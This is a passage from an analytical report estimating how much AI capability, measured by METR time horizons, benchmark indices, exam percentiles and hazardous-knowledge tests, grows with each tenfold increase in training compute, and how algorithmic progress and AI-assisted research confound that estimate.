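Small training runs give researchers more control over causes than any other kind of evidence. If they tune every model well and keep the data the same, they can attribute the improvement to compute and measure a separate elasticity for each task. They can also leave the largest model out of the fit and use it to measure how wrong their predictions are. But the public ladders described here cover only pre-training, so they miss any gain from compute that depends on post-training.

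The larger problem is that small models usually fail at the tasks that matter. Snell and colleagues had this problem with APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. On a test of 5,000 problems, those rates would mean two solutions for each of the smaller models and eight for the largest. One more or one fewer solution would greatly change the slope of a trend fitted to these results.

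The researchers fine-tuned the models and predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because no larger model trained on the same data existed. By their conversion, going from 70 to 325 billion parameters lowers loss by only 0.15 nats. On the easier benchmarks they counted an error of 0.1 nats as a success, but here it would be two-thirds of the predicted change.

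A score of exactly zero is even less informative. Suppose a small model fails all of 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task. Its true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, or it could be one in a million. Under the last section's formula, with an exponent of 0.155, 10,000 times the compute would raise the first rate to about 25% and the second to about 4%. Those figures assume that the exponent is known, but it can't be estimated from scores of zero alone.

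When small models score zero on a task, researchers can test its steps separately, measure the probability a model gives to a correct solution, or fine-tune the model first. Each method shows how performance changes with training compute, but it measures something other than the original model's success rate on the whole task. Researchers would still need models that sometimes succeed at the whole task to learn how the two measures are related.

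## Comparing released models that used different amounts of compute

Companies have trained models far larger than those in the public ladders, and outsiders have tested many of them on hard tasks. Researchers can plot these models' results against their training compute and measure the slope. They can keep better methods from inflating that slope by comparing models within a family, which is a set that one developer trains at several sizes with nearly the same methods and data.

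### The elasticity of time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured how time horizon grows with compute in two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark.

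They plotted the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute and fitted a straight line for each combination of family and benchmark. The lines could differ in height but had to share a slope, the elasticity, which was about 0.454. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the time horizon by 1.4, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 2.8. In the theoretical chain, a 1.4-fold gain took ten times the compute.

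The shared slope explained most of the variation within the groups, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would mean that every point lay exactly on its line). But the lines flattened at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that the balance between model size and data was responsible. Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same data, so the smaller models had more data relative to their size. If the smallest had more data than it could use well, the first increase in size would correct that imbalance as well as add compute, so it would help more than later increases.

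To remove this effect, they used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best balance of model size and data. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949. The elasticity of 0.454 comes from the adjusted fit, so it applies to developers who divide extra compute sensibly between size and data. It also depends on the Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had revised in 2024.

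When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the fitted lines to curve, R² rose again, to 0.972, and the elasticity still fell as compute grew. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit a little better, and they treat this result as weak evidence of flattening. If the flattening is real, ten times the compute would give today's largest models less than a 2.8-fold gain.

They don't give a margin of error for the elasticity, only for the yearly rate of algorithmic progress they calculated from it. If all of that error came from the elasticity, the elasticity would lie between about 0.25 and 0.6, and ten times the compute would give a gain of between 1.8-fold and 4-fold. Other inputs also contributed to the error, so the elasticity's true statistical margin is probably narrower.

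A bigger worry is that this margin doesn't cover what other model families might show. The thirty points aren't independent, because the same models appear in them repeatedly and Llama 3.1 has only three sizes. One unusually good or bad model would shift several points together. The horizons estimated from benchmarks also include any error in converting scores to task lengths.

Both families date from 2024, before most developers trained their models to reason at length, and none of the models comes near the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. Applying 0.454 to frontier models in 2026 assumes that the same elasticity holds for much longer tasks and for models trained differently.

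Later researchers have used the result without measuring it again. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for the share of growth in time horizon that came from better software, so the paper is not a second piece of evidence for the elasticity.

### Models from many developers

Two model families are a small sample. David Owen included more in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). According to Fogelson and colleagues, he fitted S-shaped curves relating training compute to scores on BIG-Bench and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Because he combined models from different families, he treated a FLOP in one developer's training run as equal to a FLOP in another's.

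Model families differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed this with 77 models from 21 families. It reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few underlying numbers. The first, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, alone accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models. Within each family, this number rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line differed from family to family. The fits had an R² above 0.9, which is easy to reach because most families have only three to five model sizes.

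Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and used them to predict the scores of 30 larger models. On tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, curves based on the underlying numbers predicted these scores well, while curves based on training compute did much worse. Similar curves predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require many actions in a row, from weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. Programming ability was especially useful for this prediction.

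This is useful for anyone who wants to forecast agents' performance from tests that are easy to run. It doesn't give a general gain per tenfold increase in compute, because the relation between compute and the underlying numbers varies between model families.

A newer regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all models and 45% among major developers. Company effects, which the paper interprets as proprietary technology, explain 14% to 34%, and industry-wide progress explains 3% to 10%.

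The percentages show that two companies with equal compute can have quite different models. The 32% does not measure how much compute helps. If every model in a sample had used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between them, even if ten times more would have greatly improved them all.

### The slope on a common capability scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled units. On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65.

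These capability values were calculated without using training compute or release dates. In a later comparison, capability rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute. We would expect this if errors fall as a power of compute, as in Fogelson and colleagues' theory.

To find the slope, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to each family for which they had enough data. They also found that capability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well (an R² of 0.85) through the formula

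time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Multiplying a slope per natural logarithm of compute by 3.69 therefore gives an elasticity, which can be compared with 0.454:

| Models | Capability gained with tenfold compute | Implied elasticity | Growth in time horizon with tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.66 | 4.6× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 5.5× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 2.8× |
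| Qwen 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 3.6× |
| All models together | 0.51 | 0.81 | 6.5× |

The main estimate, an average across the three Llama families, is a gain of 0.39 units for ten times the compute. That is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On WinoGrande, the common-sense benchmark that anchors the scale, a gain of this size would raise a score from 50% to about 60%.

With Qwen 2.5 included, the average is 0.37 units. If the four families were a random sample of all families, the 95% interval for the average would be about 0.25 to 0.50. For time horizon, the average corresponds to an elasticity of 0.6 and a fourfold gain, and the interval corresponds to gains of 2.5-fold to 6.4-fold. The time-horizon formula adds further error because Ho and colleagues derived it from models that differed in much more than compute.

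For the two families that Whitfill and colleagues studied, this method gives 0.44 and 0.55, close to their 0.454. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but the two estimates are not independent, because they share models and both rely on METR's measurements. The older Llama families give clearly higher values. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1, but they cannot explain it and have no strong reason to exclude the family. If Llama 3.1 is unusual, the 0.454 may be too low, because it is based on only two families and Llama 3.1 is one of them.

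A single number for each model also doesn't show what the model is especially good or bad at. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a test of real software problems than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a test of working out where a photograph was taken. A developer that concentrates on code could therefore gain more hacking ability from each tenfold increase in compute than one would estimate from the index. Only one of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, tests hacking directly, and none test help with biological weapons.

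### What distorts the slope

For the last row of the table, Ho and colleagues fitted one line to all models with known or estimated compute. Ten times the compute went with a gain of 0.51 units, about a third more than within families. This figure includes the effect of better methods, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The large sample reduces random error, giving a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.55, but it doesn't remove this bias, and three of the four families fall below the interval.

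The usual way to correct for this is to add the release date to the regression. When Ho and colleagues did so, their results implied a gain of roughly 0.28 units for ten times the compute, a little over half the uncorrected figure. They put limited trust in this estimate too. Compute and methods improved over the same years, so the data provide little basis for separating their effects, and small changes in the data could shift much of the estimated gain from one to the other.

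Comparisons between individual models can be badly misleading for the same reason. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, but used around a fifth of the training compute. Comparing only those two models would suggest that training compute has no effect on performance.

Errors in the compute estimates usually have the opposite effect. Developers of open models often publish parameter and training token counts, so researchers can calculate the compute. For most leading commercial models, researchers have to guess the compute from hardware, spending or performance. Random errors in these estimates spread the points out sideways and flatten the fitted line.

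How much errors in the compute estimates flatten the fitted line depends on how widely the models differ in compute. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude) and the true values have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the slope is about 8% too low. If the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.4 orders of magnitude, the slope is 36% too low. An error that affects a whole model family equally, such as a wrong figure for the training data its models share, moves that family's line sideways without changing its slope.

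When a developer distills a small model, by training it on the output of a larger one, the small model benefits from compute that its own training run doesn't include. It is therefore more capable than its own training compute alone would make it. Distilling the smaller models in a family from the largest narrows the capability gap between them, so the slope of capability against compute understates the effect of compute.

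Researchers disagree about which models were distilled. Whitfill and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5 partly because they believed it involved little distillation, while Ho and colleagues could include it only when they allowed distilled models. Companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation, and even the largest models may have involved it. Ho and colleagues think it possible that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. Training on text that other models wrote raises the same question about which models' compute to count.

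### Exams and coding contests

Benchmark units give little indication of how a model compares with people. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt instead compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human results. He converted each model's percentile on each exam to standard deviations, assuming human scores follow a bell curve, and took the difference.

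He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Dividing each gap by the number of tenfold increases gives:

| Exam | Gap in standard deviations | Gain per tenfold, if GPT-4 had 10 times the effective compute | Gain per tenfold, if it had 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| LSAT | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
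| GRE, verbal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

University applicants take the SAT, applicants to graduate programmes take the GRE, law school applicants take the LSAT, and school pupils take AP Calculus, a university-level exam. One standard deviation therefore means something different in each row. Greenblatt compared the models without image input because GPT-3.5 had none, so questions with pictures may have lowered GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 was also close to the maximum score on the verbal GRE, which hides any further improvement.

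The compute figure is at least as uncertain as the exam results. It starts from an outside estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. OpenAI also charged about 20 times more per token for GPT-4 at its release, which suggests that GPT-4 was roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt reasons that OpenAI probably trained GPT-3.5 on more data than was ideal for its size, to make it cheap to run, so the gap in effective compute was somewhat more than tenfold. If better methods had widened the gap to a hundredfold, the LSAT result would fall to 0.6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

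Greenblatt's second comparison uses three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. On Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, each was about one standard deviation better than the one before. He found gains of about the same size on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt had no such statement for the step from o1-preview to o1, but he considers a tenfold increase plausible.

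These steps look like the exam results, but Greenblatt is referring only to the compute for reinforcement learning, the stage in which the developer rewards a model for solving problems correctly. Suppose that stage takes 5% as much compute as pre-training. Making it ten times larger raises total training compute by only 43%, so a gain of a full standard deviation would have required much less than a tenfold increase in the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the total, the two measures rise almost together, so the same gain would require a much larger increase in total compute. Greenblatt notes that better training methods may also have helped each new model, and he doesn't adjust for how long the models reasoned during the tests.

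Above the median, each additional standard deviation of ability moves a model past fewer people than the one before. In a profession of two million people, the median person ranks 1,000,000th. By Greenblatt's figures, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, two above ranks 50,000th, three above 2,700th and four above 63rd. If ten times the compute adds one standard deviation, the first tenfold increase takes a median-level model past 700,000 people, while the fourth takes it past fewer than 3,000. But if only those few thousand specialists can do a task, the fourth increase could matter more for that task than the first three.

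## Trends over time and the share due to compute

Comparisons within a model family hold the training recipe fixed, but the families with published compute figures are well behind the frontier of 2026. Trends over time include the leading models, but nearly everything about those models changed along with their compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that the time horizons of OpenAI's models rose at nearly the same rate as the compute it used for research and training from 2018 to 2025. If compute caused all of the increase in time horizons, the elasticity would be about 1. But the trend also includes gains from better designs, improved data, reinforcement learning and letting models work longer on each task, all of which developers introduced over the same years.

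### How fast time horizons have grown

METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs each model six times on every task and estimates the model's time horizon from an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the time people took.

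In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

METR gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. It gave no interval for the period since 2024, which contains few models. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the corrected doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval corresponds to 5-fold to 11-fold growth a year.

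The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. On the old tasks, the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Measuring the same models on the new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks whose length METR had to guess. Counting the failures lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

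The evidence is thinner at the top of the range. In January, METR had human measurements for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured on that set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

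In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a stronger objection based on OpenAI's data about its own research work. From June to October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. These data cover only four months at one company. If they are typical, though, the elasticity for messy work is well below the elasticity for METR's tasks, because the same growth in compute and methods produced a smaller gain.

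### Dividing the growth

If the horizon Y is proportional to (A × C)^e, taking logarithms gives a simple relation between growth rates:

growth of horizon = elasticity × (growth of compute + growth of algorithms)

Each growth rate is the logarithm of a yearly multiple. "Algorithms" stands for A, which also includes better data, post-training and longer running time. If the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year (doubling in just under seven months) while training compute grows fivefold and algorithms add a factor of three, the elasticity is log(3.4)/log(5 × 3), or 0.45.

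The table repeats this for other rates of algorithmic progress, and for a horizon that doubles every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. Compute grows fivefold in every row.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Share of effective-compute growth due to compute | Elasticity if the horizon grows 3.4-fold | Elasticity if it grows 8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| 3× | 59% | 0.45 | 0.77 |
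| 6× | 47% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 10× | 41% | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 20× | 35% | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Ten times the compute could multiply the horizon by anything from 1.8 to nearly 20, depending on the row and column. Some combinations make little sense, because the growth rates should come from the same years. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, covers 2012 to 2023, so it fits better with the slower trend. The faster trend fits better with an estimate of about twentyfold a year, which covers 2023 to 2025. Both pairings give an exponent of 0.45, which means that ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by about 2.8.

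This looks like good support for the elasticity of 0.454 from model families, but I shouldn't count every version of it as a separate confirmation.

 

Whitfill and colleagues used the equation to solve for algorithmic progress, given an elasticity of 0.454 and METR's time horizons. They got 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Because this estimate was derived from the elasticity, putting 3.5 back into the equation only returns 0.454.

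Uncertainty about algorithms widens the range for the elasticity more than uncertainty about the trend does. Holding algorithmic progress at tenfold and varying the trend across METR's interval for growth since 2023 gives an elasticity between 0.41 and 0.62. Holding the trend at eightfold and varying progress in algorithms and data across Epoch AI's 80% interval, 2-fold to 50-fold, gives an elasticity between 0.38 and 0.90.

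The growth of compute is also uncertain. Assuming fourfold growth instead of fivefold raises the elasticity only from 0.45 to 0.49. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. If compute merely doubled in a year when algorithms improved tenfold and the horizon grew eightfold, the elasticity would be 0.69, compared with 0.53 if compute grew fivefold. Such years provide little evidence about the effect of compute, since most of the growth came from something else.

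### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on three standard text datasets. They then modified the formula that predicts loss from parameters N and training tokens D, multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The fitted factors show how many fewer parameters and tokens a later developer needs to reach the same loss.

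Researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula on models left out of the fit and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At about that rate, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 would have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which is slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. In another calculation, which averages each factor's contribution to the fall in prediction error, scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement.

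Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold saving between two models. Algorithms and compute also improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The algorithmic factor depends only on the date, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, writes in the Epoch AI essay that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A later recalculation widened the interval for the yearly gain to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

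Newer estimates tend to be higher:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× (1.5–64×) | Loss, compute and date for models from 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (2–37×) | Growth of time horizon, given an elasticity of 0.454 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (2–50×) | Scores on a common capability scale, with slopes from model families |
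| MIRI | 16–60× | Least compute that reached a given benchmark score, 2023 to 2025 |

The figures for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* come from Epoch AI's comparison. The paper also reports 20-fold from an ordinary regression and 10-fold from direct comparisons between models, whose individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a score falls once some model has reached it. For each level of a benchmark index, its author drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. His overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Each line depends on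 only a few models, and one line implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year.

Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can distill a stronger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it was distilled from at 3% of the training compute, an apparent 33-fold improvement in efficiency. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distill, so the catch-up rate is probably too high for leading models, and using it would make the elasticity estimate too low.

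The estimates also cover different kinds of progress. The 2024 paper excludes post-training, while MIRI's figures include it. Developers may also now train more directly for popular benchmarks, which would exaggerate recent progress. But some evidence doesn't depend on fitting a trend. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on an academic test. Epoch AI converts that improvement to a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

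*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year. One is the 2024 estimate, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure isn't a measurement and the other two measure different things.

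### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates express a year's progress as one multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may be a mistake. The earlier comparison of transformers with LSTMs comes from an experiment in the same paper.

Researchers removed or replaced individual features of a small modern transformer, such as its optimiser and normalisation, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in compute efficiency, but the measured improvement from combining them was 7.9-fold.

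They then trained both designs at several sizes to measure how the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in their calculation, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
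| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |

At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might have produced a total gain of only 20-fold, so a small developer would have benefited far less than the usual estimates imply.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated more than five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. Better tuning might have improved the LSTMs, and the experiments leave out data and post-training. Still, the historical record doesn't contradict the idea, because versions of Ho and colleagues' formula that let the scaling exponents change over time fitted nearly as well as the one they chose.

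The measured rate of scale-dependent algorithmic progress also depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, and this growth needs no new inventions as long as compute keeps increasing. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so algorithmic progress measured against them is zero.

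For the gain per tenfold compute, this means that the earlier table may credit algorithms with gains that really came from compute. Suppose A contains a part that grows as C^d. The decomposition becomes

growth of horizon = e × [(1 + d) × growth of compute + growth from new methods]

With the recipe fixed, the relevant elasticity is e × (1 + d). On the slower trend, with threefold algorithmic progress, e is 0.45. If half of that progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from running existing methods at larger scale, the fixed-recipe elasticity would be 0.61. If all of it did, the elasticity would be 0.76, the same as in the row that ignores algorithms. Estimates from model families don't need this adjustment, because the slope within a family already includes any gains from running its recipe at larger scale.

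### Post-training, reasoning and running time

According to Epoch AI, a study by Davidson and colleagues found that individual post-training techniques known in 2023 usually gave compute-equivalent gains of 5-fold to 30-fold. Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They apply to particular techniques on particular tasks, and a developer that combined several techniques couldn't expect the gains to multiply.

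Training models to reason before they answer improved performance more broadly. Epoch AI measured the gain by fitting a curve of benchmark scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then estimating how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1 scored as well as the curve predicted for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The gain was around tenfold across three science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models gave a similar central figure, with individual results ranging from 1-fold (no gain) to 100-fold.

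The comparison assumes that o1 was made by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The companies haven't confirmed either. Other changes made at the same time may also have caused some of the improvement.

Part of the gain comes from longer running time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of running time from that of training. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would be roughly threefold from each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, so on these tests, 10 to 20 times the running compute had about the same effect as three times the training compute. This is a rough estimate from one model, but it shows that gains from longer thinking can be mistaken for gains from training.

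Much less is known about the returns to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models probably used under 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so the first gains were very large for the compute added. That doesn't show how much the next tenfold increase would add. The best public clue is still the step from o1 to o3, where a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute coincided with a gain of about one standard deviation on competitive programming. Epoch AI also cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning methods changed the slope of improvement, so a slope measured with one method may not apply to the next.

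The returns differ between tasks. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, and creative writing and identifying where photographs were taken barely improved. Developers can reward a model automatically when a program runs or a proof checks out, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder. Finding a software flaw is closer to the tasks that can be rewarded automatically, so an average across tasks could understate the gain for hacking.

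While reinforcement learning takes only a small share of training compute, scaling it up tenfold adds little to the total. A trend measured during this period will show large gains for little extra compute, which may explain part of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, scaling it up further will add much more to total compute.

### When research compute drives algorithms

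So far, algorithms have improved at a rate that has nothing to do with the supply of compute. In practice researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage would slow algorithms as well. Whitfill and colleagues represent this with a standard model from economics:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ says how much more experiments help, and β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, the horizon grows at a rate of

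elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research and training compute

OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so the product that multiplies the growth rate is close to 1. Increasing training compute alone tenfold multiplies the horizon by 2.8, but increasing compute for both training and experiments tenfold eventually multiplies it by almost ten. A cap on single training runs would therefore have a very different effect from a general shortage of chips.

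Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are greater for longer and more reliable horizons because these come later, so more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. If the elasticity also declines as compute grows, as their curved fit suggested, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

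The projected dates are now outdated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 129 days, it would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in mid-2027. Even at the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would get there in early 2028. The argument that a compute slowdown delays progress doesn't depend on those dates, but it assumes that compute is the only input to research.

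Researchers' labour is the obvious omission. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding it, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, a small change. But AI systems can add labour much faster than a company can hire. If research labour grew tenfold a year in the same formula, and compute had been growing fivefold, the cut would be only about 30%. (AI labour also needs compute to run, so the two wouldn't be fully independent.)

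METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain.

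For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with no change in compute growth, better algorithms would have to multiply effective compute by about 34 a year, up from an assumed three. This also assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute and that compute grows fivefold a year.

That is high enough to raise doubts about the index. METR warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts the acceleration but notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

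The finding also doesn't refute the compute model outright. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but in the model, compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. If the best methods show their advantage only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, more researchers can't fully replace large experiments. For example, a team limited to small runs in 2017 would have seen much less reason to switch to the transformer.

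## Tests of dangerous capabilities

The slopes so far come from prediction error, exams, software tasks and general benchmarks. Regulators care more about hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research, and AI capabilities in these areas may not improve at the same rate. Applying a general slope to them takes two conversions. The first is from general capability to a score on a test of the dangerous skill, and that skill may depend on unusual data or long chains of actions. The second is from that score to harm, which also depends on the attacker's skill, equipment and opponents.

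Training compute is also unpublished for the strongest models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 releases, and there seems to be no reliable outside estimate. Tests of those models show what AI could do on a certain date, but rarely how much a tenfold increase in compute adds. To measure that, researchers have to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models are weaker, but their training compute is usually known.

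### Hazardous knowledge in open models

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected 26 chat models, found or estimated the training compute of 21, and compared compute with scores on the test. Models trained with more compute generally had more hazardous knowledge, as did models with higher general capability.

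This is good evidence that dangerous knowledge rises with compute, but it doesn't show how fast. Ren and colleagues used a rank correlation, which only measures whether models rank in the same order on two scales. The correlation would be perfect whether ten times the compute added one percentage point or twenty. The models also came from many developers, so better methods may explain part of the pattern.

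*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) gives scores by model size. On the biology questions, Meta's Llama 3 models rose from about 55% with 1 billion parameters to about 85% with 405 billion, and Qwen 2.5 followed a similar pattern. If the largest and smallest Llama models trained on the same amount of data, the largest used 405 times as much compute, or 2.6 orders of magnitude more. Guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right, so the table also removes that effect:

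| Measure | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters | Change with tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 55% | 85% | +12 points |
| Questions known, after removing guesses | 40% | 80% | +15 points |
| Questions not known | 60% | 20% | Falls by a third |

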